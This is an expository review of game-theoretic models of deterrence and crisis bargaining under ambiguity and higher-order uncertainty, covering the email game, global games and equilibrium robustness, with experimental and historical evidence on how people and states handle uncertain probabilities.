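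With known odds, peace is impossible. The small countries get at least 10 between them after a breakdown and only 9 under peace, so at least one must expect to gain by walking out. But suppose the large country ties its choice to an event whose probability nobody knows. If the event occurs, the large country will punish country 1 after a breakdown and favour country 2 after a peace. If the event does not occur, it will do the reverse. Country 1 therefore does worse if the event occurs, and country 2 does worse if it doesn't. Each cooperates if it acts as though its own bad case had a probability of at least 5/9. No single probability can meet both conditions, but both can be met if the countries are ambiguity-averse, because each then puts extra weight on the case it fears. With constant ambiguity aversion and even second-order odds, k needs to be only about 0.22.

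The punishment must also be credible. The large country cannot see who walked out, and it gets 1 for punishing the right country and 0 for punishing the wrong one. It is willing to punish either only if it thinks both are equally likely to have walked out, which makes punishing worth 1/2. Peace therefore requires that staying neutral be worth no more than 1/2 to the large country under the strictest equilibrium concept in the paper, which derives beliefs about unexpected moves from tiny mistakes. Sequential optimality alone allows neutrality to be worth up to 1, because it lets the large country blame different countries depending on whether the event occurred.

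Hanany and colleagues generalise from this. Suppose an observer knows the payoffs but not the players' beliefs, and assumes only that all players share the same ones. Ambiguity aversion never rules out an equilibrium that the observer would otherwise consider possible, and in some games it adds new ones. If the beliefs are fixed, however, ambiguity aversion can replace every equilibrium with another. If the observer allows the players to have different beliefs, ambiguity aversion adds no new equilibria, because ambiguity-neutral players with suitably different beliefs would behave in the same way. Bade reaches a similar conclusion for dynamically consistent players.

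In the running example, ambiguity produces no new strategies, even when beliefs are shared. When each side has only a range of probabilities, both behave exactly like ordinary players who know that p is 0.3 and q is 0.5. Only the Challenger worries about p and only the Defender worries about q, so they never put extra weight on opposite values of the same unknown. The chance of war still depends on the true values. It is 0.25 if p and q are 0.3 and 0.5, but 0.17 if they are 0.2 and 0.4. In the second case, an analyst who inferred p and q from the players' behaviour would overestimate both.

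Ambiguity aversion can add equilibria, which makes predictions less definite, but it can also make a particular equilibrium less sensitive to beliefs. Hanany and colleagues call an equilibrium robust to increased ambiguity aversion if it survives however much more ambiguity-averse the players become. They prove that if each player expects a different payoff under each candidate distribution, enough aversion makes such an equilibrium hold for almost any weights on those distributions. In one of their games, ambiguity-neutral players keep to an equilibrium only if they give the less favourable of two distributions a weight of at least 1/3. When the players' ambiguity aversion is k = 1, a weight of about 0.16 is enough.

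The theorem applies to a firm that keeps a competitor out by bluffing. An incumbent with medium costs produces as much as a low-cost firm would, so a potential entrant cannot tell the two apart. If at least one candidate distribution makes entry unprofitable, and some further conditions hold, a sufficiently cautious entrant stays out, even where an ordinary entrant with the same beliefs would enter.

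This kind of robustness is narrower than a government would need. The players may change the weights on the candidate distributions but not the list of candidates, so the theorem does not help advisers who disagree about where a range should end.

### Deliberate vagueness

Governments sometimes create uncertainty on purpose. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, give the example of Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to prove this beyond doubt because he thought proving it would encourage his enemies to attack.

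In their model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove, which never attacks in equilibrium, a hawk, which attacks even a small power known to be armed, or an opportunist, which attacks only if the chance that the small power is armed is low enough. The small power is usually normal but occasionally "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists.

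If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power can expect an attack from opportunists as well as hawks, so a small power always tries to build weapons when they are cheap enough. If it can refuse inspections, the big power's doubt protects it even when it is unarmed, so a normal small power may rely on concealment instead of investing in weapons. An armed small power also stays silent, because the big power would take voluntary disclosure as a sign that the small power was crazy. This belief passes D1, a strict test of beliefs about unexpected moves.

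Whether the big power should want inspections depends on how much weapons cost. If they cost so much that the small power would not build them even under inspection, concealment has no benefit for the big power. At somewhat lower costs, every type of big power prefers concealment because it reduces the chance that the small power arms. If weapons are cheaper still, concealment does little to stop the small power from arming, and some opportunists would rather know when they can attack safely. The small power may also lose from concealment, because some opportunists will attack it by mistake when it is armed.

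The "strategic ambiguity" in Baliga and Sjöström's title means refusing to send an informative signal. Nobody in their model faces ambiguity in the decision theorist's sense. The big power has a single prior, knows how often each type of small power invests, and applies Bayes' rule to a refusal. They solve the game for an ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The large country in the peace negotiations, by contrast, makes the odds themselves unknown.

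The model can include ambiguity if the big power knows only a range for the chance that a weapons programme succeeds, and judges by the worst case. As long as a normal small power sometimes invests and sometimes does not, the chance of attack must stay at the level that makes it indifferent between the two. The small power therefore invests less often, and the big power attacks as often as before. This is an original calculation, and it assumes that the small power knows the true chance of success.

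## When neither side knows what the other believes

The equilibria with ambiguity still required each side to know the other's range of probabilities. In a real crisis, the Challenger has to guess what the Defender believes, because a soft Defender's response to a threat depends on those beliefs. Figures without a cited source are original calculations.

In the running example, suppose p is 0.4 and a soft Challenger is considering a bluff. Suppose also that the Defender expects every Challenger to threaten, so it learns nothing from a threat. If the Defender puts q at 0.75, a soft Defender resists, R is 1, and the bluff loses 10. If it puts q at 0.85, a soft Defender gives in, R is 0.4, and the bluff is worth 2. The Challenger knows its own type, but it needs to know the Defender's estimate of q. It should bluff only if it is more than 5/6 sure that the estimate is 0.85 rather than 0.75.

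If the Defender instead expects soft Challengers to stay quiet, it will treat any threat as genuine, and a soft Defender will give in whatever its estimate of q. So s also depends on what the Defender thinks b is, and b depends on what the Challenger expects s to be. Harsanyi avoided this endless regress by assuming that both sides know p and q.

### Strike or wait

Long chains of belief are easier to follow in a simpler game, where two states simultaneously decide whether to strike or wait. The table shows each state's own payoffs, which are the same for both sides.

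| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | −6 |
| Strike | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are rescaled from an example in Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000), which takes it from van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). A war in which the state has struck is worth 0, and peace is worth more. It is an equilibrium for both states to wait, and also for both to strike. If the rival waits with probability y, waiting is worth 4y − 6(1 − y), so a state should wait if y is at least 0.6.

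Suppose each state has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, meaning that it strikes regardless of what it expects the other to do. If both sides know this figure, peace is easy to sustain. A peaceful state that expects other peaceful states to wait puts its chance of being struck at 1 per cent, and it would strike only if that chance exceeded 40 per cent.

### The email game

Doubt about what the other side knows can do much more damage. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied two players who must coordinate when only one of them has been told which of two games they are playing. His idea also applies to the strike-or-wait game.

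State A has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, and state B is certainly peaceful. If A is peaceful, its computer automatically sends B a message to confirm this. B's computer acknowledges the message, A's computer acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. Each state sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, and then strikes or waits.

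Suppose B receives nothing. Either A is hostile, which has a probability of 0.01, or A is peaceful and its first message got lost, which has a probability of 0.0099. B therefore puts the probability that A is hostile at just over 50 per cent. This is above 40 per cent, so B strikes.

Next, suppose A is peaceful but gets no acknowledgement. Either its own message got lost or B's reply did, and the first is slightly more likely. If A's message got lost, B has received nothing and will strike. A therefore puts the chance of being struck above one half and strikes too.

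B faces the same problem if it receives A's first message but no answer to its reply. The reply probably got lost, in which case A has heard nothing and will strike. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both states strike no matter how many messages get through.

When A is peaceful, the computers send 100 messages on average before one gets lost. By then both states know that A is peaceful, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. The original game requires common knowledge, which means all the levels. Rubinstein points out that even a very large finite number of levels can leave players in a very different situation from common knowledge.

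The argument works only if silence is alarming enough to start it. If A were hostile only one time in a thousand, B would usually be right to blame silence on a lost message, and there would be an equilibrium in which peaceful states wait. Such an equilibrium also exists if peace is valuable enough. If both payoffs from waiting were 2 higher, a state would strike only if it put the chance of being struck above 60 per cent, and silence raises that estimate only to about 50 per cent.

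### Two slightly different estimates

Computers that endlessly acknowledge each other's messages are an artificial source of doubt, but van Damme and Carlsson showed that small errors in the players' estimates of the payoffs can have the same effect.

Let v be the value of peace, so that waiting is worth v if the rival waits and v − 10 if the rival strikes. In the table, v is 4. If v is above 10, a state should wait even if it is sure to be struck, and if v is below 0, it should strike even if its rival is sure to wait. If v is between 0 and 10 and both states know it, both equilibria exist. Morris and Shin analyze the case where each state instead sees v plus a private error, assuming that the errors are normally distributed and that the states have no prior information about v.

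A state with an estimate below 0 strikes. A state with an estimate just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0. Waiting is then worth at most about −5, so this state strikes too. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a state strikes at any estimate up to about 1.5 by the same reasoning. But then a state with an estimate just above 1.5 has to worry that its rival's estimate is just below 1.5. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the boundary to 2.5, 3.1 and 3.6, and eventually to 5.

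The same argument also works downward from high estimates. States with estimates above 10 always wait, which makes waiting safe for states a little below 10, and so on down to 5. The only strategy left is to wait if the estimate is above 5 and strike if it is below. A state at the boundary thinks its rival is equally likely to strike or wait, so its expected payoff from waiting is v − 5, which is zero.

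The boundary stays at 5 however small the errors are. Suppose v is 4 and the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Both states will almost certainly estimate v to be between 3.7 and 4.3. Both strike because their estimates are below 5, even though both know that peace is better than war.

Van Damme and Carlsson prove the general result for games with two players and two actions each. As the errors shrink, the players must choose what John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium in which both players take the action that is best for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to take either action. At v = 4, that action is to strike.

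### Kajii and Morris's test

Lost messages and noisy estimates are two kinds of doubt. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive every kind of small doubt. They call an equilibrium robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium that produces almost the same behaviour. A nearby game has the same players and actions as the original and, with high probability, the same payoffs, with each player knowing its own payoffs.

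Their main condition depends on how confident each player needs to be. Call an equilibrium (d₁, d₂)-dominant if player 1's action is a best reply whenever it gives the other player's equilibrium action a probability of at least d₁, and likewise for player 2 with d₂. Kajii and Morris call this p-dominance, but p already stands for the Defender's credibility here. If

d₁ + d₂ < 1,

the equilibrium is robust.

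At v = 4, each state needs a confidence of 0.6 to wait. These add up to 1.2, so peace fails the condition. Each state needs a confidence of only 0.4 to strike, which adds up to 0.8, so war passes. Failing a sufficient condition does not prove that peace is fragile, but the authors also show that when a game of this size has two such equilibria, only the risk-dominant one is robust, apart from ties.

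The working version of the paper, Kajii and Morris (1995), also gives a bound on how much a small doubt can matter. If e is the probability that the payoffs are not the original ones, and both players need the same confidence d, there is an equilibrium in which both take the robust action with probability at least

1 − e(1 − d)/(1 − 2d).

With a 1 per cent doubt and d = 0.4, this is 97 per cent. The robust action is to strike at v = 4 but to wait at v = 6, so a 1 per cent doubt need not reduce the chance of peace by more than 3 percentage points.

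This guarantee is still weaker than a government would want, because it does not rule out an attack. Both sides striking is also an equilibrium at v = 6, even when there is no doubt.

Doubt can spread from one state to the other only if their information is correlated. Kajii and Morris prove that if the players' types are independent, every strict equilibrium (one in which a player would lose by changing its action) is robust. Peace at v = 4 is a strict equilibrium, so it is robust under independence. The usual deterrence game draws the two types independently, so it leaves out the mechanism that destroys peace in the email game. Real governments' information is correlated because they read the same news and spy on each other.

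The theorem also assumes a common prior. In an example Kajii and Morris give without one, the possible situations form a row, with a hostile state only at one end. Each government can narrow the truth down to two neighbouring situations, and is nearly sure that the true one is the one closer to the hostile end. Both governments thought beforehand that the hostile end was very unlikely, but each now expects the other to be more alarmed than itself. If each is more than 90 per cent sure that the closer situation is the true one, war follows in every situation in the row, even at v = 9, where a 10 per cent chance that the rival will wait is enough to justify waiting. Since rival governments have little reason to share a prior, the theorem offers them only limited reassurance.

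With three players, even a game's only equilibrium can fail the test. In another of Kajii and Morris's examples, each player can take a safe payoff of 1/4 or try to choose the opposite side of a coin from one of the others. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. But however small the doubt, they can construct a nearby game in which nobody ever plays safe.

### Selecting any outcome

Kajii and Morris treat a doubt as small if it is improbable before the players learn anything. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) argue that a genuine situation of incomplete information has no such earlier stage, and that an analyst can observe only some levels of the players' beliefs about beliefs. They therefore count two situations as close if the players' beliefs in one nearly match those in the other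 up to some high level, even if they differ completely above it.

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem concerns rationalizable actions, the actions a player could choose while believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. At v = 4, both striking and waiting are rationalizable. The theorem states that for any rationalizable action in a finite model, there is a situation arbitrarily close to the original in which that action is the only rationalizable one, and it remains the only one under any sufficiently small further change. The proof assumes that for each action, some possible payoffs make it strictly best whatever the rival does.

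A variant of the email game shows how doubt about the other side's beliefs can produce peace. Suppose A has an even chance of being a pacifist, which waits whatever it expects B to do, and half of all messages get lost. A sends the first message only if it is not a pacifist. If B receives nothing, it puts the chance that A is a pacifist at 2/3, which is above 0.6, so it waits. If an ordinary A gets no reply, it puts the chance that B received nothing at 2/3, so it waits too. The same reasoning applies to each later message, so everyone waits. If A had an even chance of being hostile instead, everyone would strike. After 20 messages, beliefs in the two versions match for about the first 20 levels, yet everyone still waits in the first version and strikes in the second.

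Kajii and Morris would not count either version as close to the original game, because A has an even chance of being unusual. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the initial doubt must be small, some games still select the risk-dominant action, here striking, but none selects waiting. So the two theorems conflict only if "close" means the same thing in both.

Weinstein and Yildiz also describe a more ordinary way to change the outcome, based on work by Morris and Shin. Suppose both states see a public report about v as well as their private estimates. A bad enough report moves the boundary between striking and waiting up towards 10, and a good enough one moves it down towards 0, even when the private estimates are much more accurate. Each state gives the report extra weight because it knows its rival has seen it too. Published inspection results might therefore do more for peace than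 better secret intelligence on both sides.

The theorem implies that a prediction from a refinement such as D1, the test of beliefs about unexpected threats, survives small changes in beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy, in which case the refinement was not needed. But the theorem does not directly cover the deterrence game, because it assumes that each plan can be strictly best whatever the other side does. If the Challenger makes no threat, a Defender that plans to resist gets the same payoff as one that plans to give in, so neither plan can meet that condition.

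Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this assumption relaxes essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. In the strike-or-wait game, if it were common knowledge that no state would strike a rival that was sure to wait, no chain of doubt leading to war could start, and both waiting would always be an equilibrium. If it were common knowledge that neither state was a pacifist, no chain could force them to wait. Governments can probably rule out pacifists more easily than they can rule out a rival determined to strike. If so, the changes in belief that lead to war are more plausible than those that lead to peace.

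It also seems implausible that anyone reasons through 20 levels of belief. Kajii and Morris report an argument by Rubinstein and others that players with limited reasoning might ignore these higher levels and act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris see no reason to presume this, and suggest that without common knowledge such players might choose an action that is part of an equilibrium whatever the details, which at v = 4 means striking. A government could also reach the same result without any higher-order reasoning by treating the rival's choice as a coin toss, as Morris and Shin point out.

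### Weapons and strategic risk

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, compare a model with complete information to one with strategic risk, in which the two sides have different information about their situation. With complete information, more weapons always help to keep the peace, but under strategic risk they can make peace either easier or harder to sustain.

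They explain the difference by separating predatory motives for war, the desire to exploit a rival that is waiting, from pre-emptive ones, the fear of being struck. In the following numbers, which illustrate the distinction but do not come from their model, peace is always worth 4.

| Size of both arsenals | Strike a waiting rival | Both strike | Wait and be struck | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
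| Small | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.60 |
| Large | −10 | −12 | −14 | 0.125 |

As arsenals grow, a state gains steadily less from striking a rival that waits, so the predatory motive weakens. This would be the only effect that mattered if each state were sure that the other would wait. But with medium-sized arsenals, a state that is struck while waiting also does much worse than it would if both states struck. Each state must then be more than 50% confident that its rival will wait before it will wait too, and a little noise in the states' estimates is enough to cause war. With large arsenals, a state can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so its rival gains little by striking first and peace becomes robust again.

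Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that inequality in military strength can help keep the peace. Kajii and Morris's condition suggests one reason. Suppose the stronger state still needs a confidence of 0.6 to wait, but the weaker one has so little to gain from striking that it needs only 0.2. The sum is 0.8, so peace is robust.

These results apply when striking becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to strike. In the deterrence game, however, a Challenger's threat becomes less attractive as the Defender becomes more likely to resist. A small doubt about the other side's intentions can therefore make a Challenger more cautious, so we cannot assume in general that such doubt leads to war.

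### Mistrust and misunderstanding

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of imperfect information that can cause conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the adversary wants or can do, and misperception is imperfect observation of its actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived in the past or how much it now trusts you.

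Their simplest model is a strike-or-wait game in which each state may be a "bad" type that always strikes. They point out that the level of mistrust is common knowledge in this model. With the payoffs used here, peace is possible if mistrust is at most 40 per cent. In the email game, mistrust starts at only 1 per cent, but peace breaks down because of misunderstanding.

Misunderstanding can also build up when states interact repeatedly. Suppose each state has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, and there is a 1 per cent chance that B will misread a harmless naval exercise by A as preparation for an attack. If B thinks it sees such preparations, it puts the chance that A is hostile at just over 50 per cent and mobilises. A sees B mobilise but does not know about the misreading, so it has to take seriously that B may have been hostile all along. If A knew what B thought it had seen, it could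 try to explain that the exercise was harmless.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a single misperception of this kind can start a long spiral of conflict, and that some spirals never end. Andrew Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that wars between states that both want peace should be a small share of conflicts. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated model, conflicts between such states can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misperception shrinks towards zero.

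Their examples include a 2022 speech in which China's defence minister said that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. American officials took this as an escalation, while the Chinese side said it was restating existing policy. Each government can know exactly what was said in such a case and still be wrong about how the other interprets it.

### Players nobody has counted

All these models assume that the players at least know who is in the game. Dam (2026) drops that assumption in *First Attack, Final Offensive*. An agent has found another one nearby and, without knowing who else is there, must strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, whichever gives the agent the longest expected survival.

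Suppose one course would be best if no unseen agent ever acted. Dam proves that it remains best, whatever else the agent believes, exactly when the agent puts the probability that an unseen agent will act at no more than

m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Here m is the extra survival time the favoured course would bring if no unseen agent acted, a is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and n is the number of steps after the first. The formula applies when n is at least 2 and the agent has not observed that either course would destroy it.

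In Dam's example, the visible rival is certain to keep attacking, and the agent has a 90% chance of surviving an otherwise quiet step. Over three steps in total, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The difference, m, is about 0.72, which makes the threshold about 0.445. With 200 later steps, the threshold falls to 0.039.

The threshold is below one half for every course of action, because an unseen agent might attack after the favoured course and help after the alternative. If the agent assumes that no unseen agent will help it, and knows everything about the visible agent, the threshold for collaborating can approach 1, but the threshold for striking stays below one half.

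This result concerns one agent's decision, not an equilibrium. It also allows for the least convenient belief about the unseen agents, much as Weinstein and Yildiz allow for the least convenient higher-order beliefs. That belief may be far-fetched if the favoured course is collaboration, since strangers would have to punish cooperation, but it is much less far-fetched if the favoured course is a first strike, since the victim may well have allies who would retaliate.

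## Evidence on how people treat uncertain probabilities

Every model of deterrence rests on an assumption about how players handle unknown probabilities. Players may average over the possible values, plan for the worst case, or do something no theorist has modelled. Researchers have looked for evidence in laboratory bets, surveys of offenders, and the record of crises between states. Figures without a cited source are original calculations.

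### Dislike of ambiguity or bad arithmetic

Someone who prefers to bet on Ellsberg's urn with a known mixture of colors, rather than the one with an unknown mixture, may dislike unknown probabilities or may be bad at averaging over the possible mixtures. The difference matters for governments, because analysts could correct an averaging error but would not necessarily change a dislike of unknown probabilities.

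Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, separated the two explanations by adding urns that are complicated but not ambiguous. He recruited 142 people at the University of British Columbia. They chose a colour to bet on in each of four urns, then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars for 104 of them and 20 dollars for the other 38.

| Contents of the urn (10 balls) | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
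|---|---|---|
| 5 red and 5 black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown mix | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| A random draw sets the number of red balls, from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chance | 0.95 | 7.74 |

The overall chance of winning, found by multiplying out the odds, is one half for every urn except the unknown one. A player who averages over the possible probabilities, and has no reason to expect one colour more than the other, would set the same price for all four urns, but only 22 of the 142 subjects did.

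The two departures from averaging nearly always occurred together. Of the 23 subjects who gave the three urns with known odds the same price, 22 also gave that price to the unknown urn. Of the 119 who did not, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the first. Halevy concludes that a theory of how people respond to ambiguity must also explain why they fail to multiply out known odds. Maxmin and the smooth rule, as usually stated, do not, because they assume people multiply out known odds correctly.

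Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a weaker link between multiplying out the odds correctly and being neutral towards ambiguity. They tested 115 students in France, 75 of them from an elite engineering school, with bets that paid €50. Of the 17 students who multiplied out the odds correctly, 4 still disliked the ambiguous urn, and all 4 were engineering students. Of the 30 who were neutral towards ambiguity, 17 failed to multiply out the odds. Among the engineering students, 20 per cent were neutral towards ambiguity, compared with 37.5 per cent of the other students.

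Mathematical training therefore does not seem to remove the dislike of ambiguity, but arithmetic still appears to play some part in it. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a later study by Halevy in which only 20 to 30 per cent of subjects remained non-neutral towards ambiguity after he taught them to multiply out the odds.

### Negotiators in Paris

Most subjects in such experiments are students. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti instead interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. Forty-three were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others came from NGOs or universities. Each interview took about 15 minutes, and each participant had a one in fifty chance of playing for a real €50 prize.

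Participants compared an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to three others. The first held 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A coin toss would decide whether the second was all red or all black. For the third, one expert said all the balls were red and another said they were all black. The third urn is the closest to a government's situation, since a government's advisers may be equally well qualified and still disagree.

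Berger and Bosetti found that the policymakers were generally averse to ambiguity, and not necessarily because they were unable to multiply out the odds. According to *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, most of the policymakers, and most of the students in a parallel experiment, treated simple compound bets correctly when the odds were known but not when they were subjective. Policymakers with more quantitative training handled the coin-toss urn differently from the rest but had much the same attitude to ambiguity.

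This is some of the best evidence that officials share the attitude Ellsberg described. It does not show that they follow the maxmin rule, because any rule that puts some extra weight on bad cases would produce the same choices. Halevy's prices suggest that the extra weight is moderate. If his subjects thought the unknown urn could hold any mixture and valued money in proportion to the amount, they would have considered the bet worthless under maxmin. Under the same assumptions, the average prices for both prizes imply an alpha-maxmin weight w of about 0.6 on the worst case, just above the 0.58 needed to stop the hard Challenger in the earlier example.

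### When success is unlikely

The urns above had roughly even odds, but a Challenger near the cut-off of 10/11 has only about one chance in ten that the Defender will give in. People treat such long odds differently from even ones.

In another experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 94 students to value simple and two-stage bets that had the same overall odds of winning €50. On average, the students valued the two-stage bet €0.36 less than the simple one when the chance of winning was 1/12, €1.20 less when it was 1/2, and €2.23 less when it was 11/12. The trend was statistically significant only among students who saw the two-stage bets first. All the odds in this experiment were known, but Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people became more averse to ambiguity as winning became more likely, and others in which people preferred two-stage bets when winning was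 unlikely.

Research on crime has found a similar reversal for punishment. *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk* (Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues, 2011) used hypothetical choices given to college students and data from the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed more than 1,300 serious juvenile offenders for seven years after conviction (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*). A vague risk deterred people more than a definite one of the same size when they thought detection was unlikely, and less when they thought it was likely.

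If states behave the same way, a vague 0.9 deters less than a precise 0.9. Suppose a hard Challenger thinks that p lies between 0.86 and 0.98 and that soft Defenders always give in. A threat is then worth 0.54 at the bottom of the range and −0.78 at the top. A Challenger that knew p to be 0.92, the midpoint, would not make the threat, but one that seeks ambiguity, with w at 0.3, values the threat at about 0.14 and makes it.

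The evidence on offenders weakens the earlier advice that a Defender should keep its rival guessing about how it would respond to an attack. That advice assumed a cautious rival. The evidence suggests that vagueness helps a Defender that looks unlikely to resist but harms one that looks likely to, so a Defender with a p of about 0.9 would do better to be clear.

Unlike the urn experiments, the study measures deterrence, but offenders are only loosely analogous to states. A state deciding whether to carry out a threat may have to guess whether its opponent is bluffing, which police do not usually have to do when enforcing the law. States also use intelligence services to estimate risks, whereas teenagers judge their risk of arrest without them.

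### Experiments with several players

Games are closer to deterrence than bets on an urn are, because each player's result depends on what others choose. Economists have begun to study ambiguity in games, as in a 2015 coordination-game experiment by David Kelsey and Sara le Roux. *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, by Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, reports a much larger test than the urn experiments, with 1,500 participants representative of the Spanish population. Each member of a group decided how much to contribute to a common effort, which succeeded only if the total was large enough. In one version, the players did not know the odds governing the chance of success and the effort required.

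A model with maxmin players predicts that people will contribute more when these odds are ambiguous. On average, the ambiguity did not affect how much participants contributed, but the effect varied with their attitude to ordinary risk.

This result counts against assuming that everyone in a game follows maxmin, even if many people dislike ambiguous urns. However, the average can be zero because people respond in opposite directions. The players also shared a goal, whereas a Challenger and a Defender want different things, so we can't infer from this result whether ambiguity would make either side more cautious in a crisis.

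### Fifty-eight crises between states

For states, the evidence has to come from history. Signorino and Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* uses 58 crises from 1885 to 1983 in which one state tried to stop another from attacking a third. The attack came in 24 of them. Earlier researchers had analysed the same crises with standard statistical methods, which ignore that each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Signorino and Tarar instead use a deterrence game as their statistical model.

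In their game, the Challenger attacks or does nothing, and the Defender then fights or gives in. Each payoff is the sum of a part that everyone can observe and a private part drawn from a normal distribution. Let D be the observable part of the Defender's payoff from fighting, minus that from giving in. With the variance of each private part set to 1, the chance that the Defender fights is

p = Φ(D / √2),

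where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. The chance that the Challenger attacks is

Φ([p × WAR + (1 − p) × ACQ − SQ] / √(p² + (1 − p)² + 1)),

using the observable parts of the Challenger's payoffs. The numerator is what the Challenger can expect to gain by attacking, as in the solved game. Signorino and Tarar then estimate how the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances, trade and other factors affect each payoff.

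The model correctly classifies the Challenger's choice in 56 of the 58 crises, while always predicting no attack would be correct in 34. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because Signorino and Tarar fitted the model's 21 coefficients to the same crises.

A better test, though still only modest evidence, comes from two well-chosen crises that were left out when the model was re-estimated. In 1937 Soviet troops seized disputed islands on the border of Japanese-controlled Manchukuo, and withdrew after Japan matched their forces. In 1938 they occupied a hill on the same border, Japan sent half as many troops as the Soviet Union, and the two sides fought. The model, estimated from the other 56 crises, predicts almost certain Soviet restraint in the first case and a 97 per cent chance of war in the second.

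The estimates also support one of the odder results of the solved game, that war can become more likely as a Defender becomes more credible. The table gives the estimated results for three hypothetical crises. Trade and arms transfers between the Defender and the state it protects also rise from one row to the next.

| Defender's side's forces, relative to the Challenger's | Chance of deterrence | Chance of war | Chance of deterrence if the Defender has nuclear weapons | Chance of war if the Defender has nuclear weapons |
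|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 |

Strengthening a very weak Defender makes it willing to fight before it is strong enough to deter the Challenger. In the first row, nuclear weapons raise the chance that the Defender fights from 2 to 99 per cent, but the Challenger still attacks.

The 99 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks because it depends on a coefficient of 6.65, with a standard error of 2.64, for the effect of nuclear weapons on the Defender's payoff from war. The coefficient's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 11.8. With every other estimate held fixed, the chance that the Defender fights is 13 per cent at the bottom of this interval and almost 100 per cent at the top. Errors in the other coefficients could widen or narrow that range. Even so, a government clearly cannot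 use the data to determine whether p is 0.90 or 0.92.

The model also cannot show how Challengers treated their uncertainty about p. Signorino and Tarar assume that the Challenger knows the distribution of the Defender's private payoffs and averages over it, as in Harsanyi's lottery. They have to fix the variance of the private payoffs at 1 because they cannot estimate it from the data separately from the coefficients. A good fit is therefore not evidence that Challengers averaged rather than used maxmin or any other rule.

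### Crises that never started

As Signorino and Tarar acknowledge, the sample is also limited to cases where one side had already made a threat and the other had answered it. It therefore omits cases where deterrence worked so well that nobody made a threat.

In the running example with p = 0.7, only hard Challengers threaten and only hard Defenders fight, so 70 per cent of crises end in war. That share is the same whether q is 0.1 or 0.9, but the overall chance of war rises from 7 per cent to 63 per cent. A historian with a perfect record of every crisis could therefore estimate p but would learn nothing about q. If p is above 10/11, there are no crises, and the record looks the same as it would if no state had ever wanted to challenge another.

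Selection can also make a successful deterrent look harmful. In all three hypothetical crises, adding a military alliance between the Defender and the state it protects raises the estimated chance of war to 99 per cent or more. Signorino and Tarar suggest that a Challenger expects an allied Defender to fight, and so starts a crisis only if it is ready for war. Alliances could then prevent most crises while making the few that occur more dangerous. To test this, researchers would need data on the earlier stage, when states decide whether to make a threat. Signorino and Tarar say this would require many more cases and a major effort to collect the data.

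### From small bets to governments

Higher stakes do not seem to make people less averse to ambiguity, at least within the range that experimenters can afford. Halevy's subjects priced bets on the unknown urn 17 per cent below bets on the known one when the prize was $2, and 20 per cent below when it was $20. But no experiment can use a war as the stake, and a bet that pays either something or nothing is a poor model of a choice in which both options could end in disaster.

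Berger and Bosetti concede that relatively little evidence shows that choices between urns predict behaviour in other settings, though some studies have found that they do. They also mention the competence hypothesis, that people are more willing to bet on their own judgement in subjects they feel they know well. A general who would avoid an urn with unknown contents might still bet on his own reading of the enemy. Governments also decide in groups, where a cautious minister may be outvoted.

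The strongest evidence is that people differ in how they treat uncertain probabilities. Some of Halevy's subjects averaged the possible probabilities, but most did not, and those who did not varied in what they did instead. A Defender therefore cannot assume that its rival follows any particular rule. In the model, the rival's private type should include its attitude to ambiguity as well as its payoffs, and the Defender would need to assign probabilities to the possible attitudes too.

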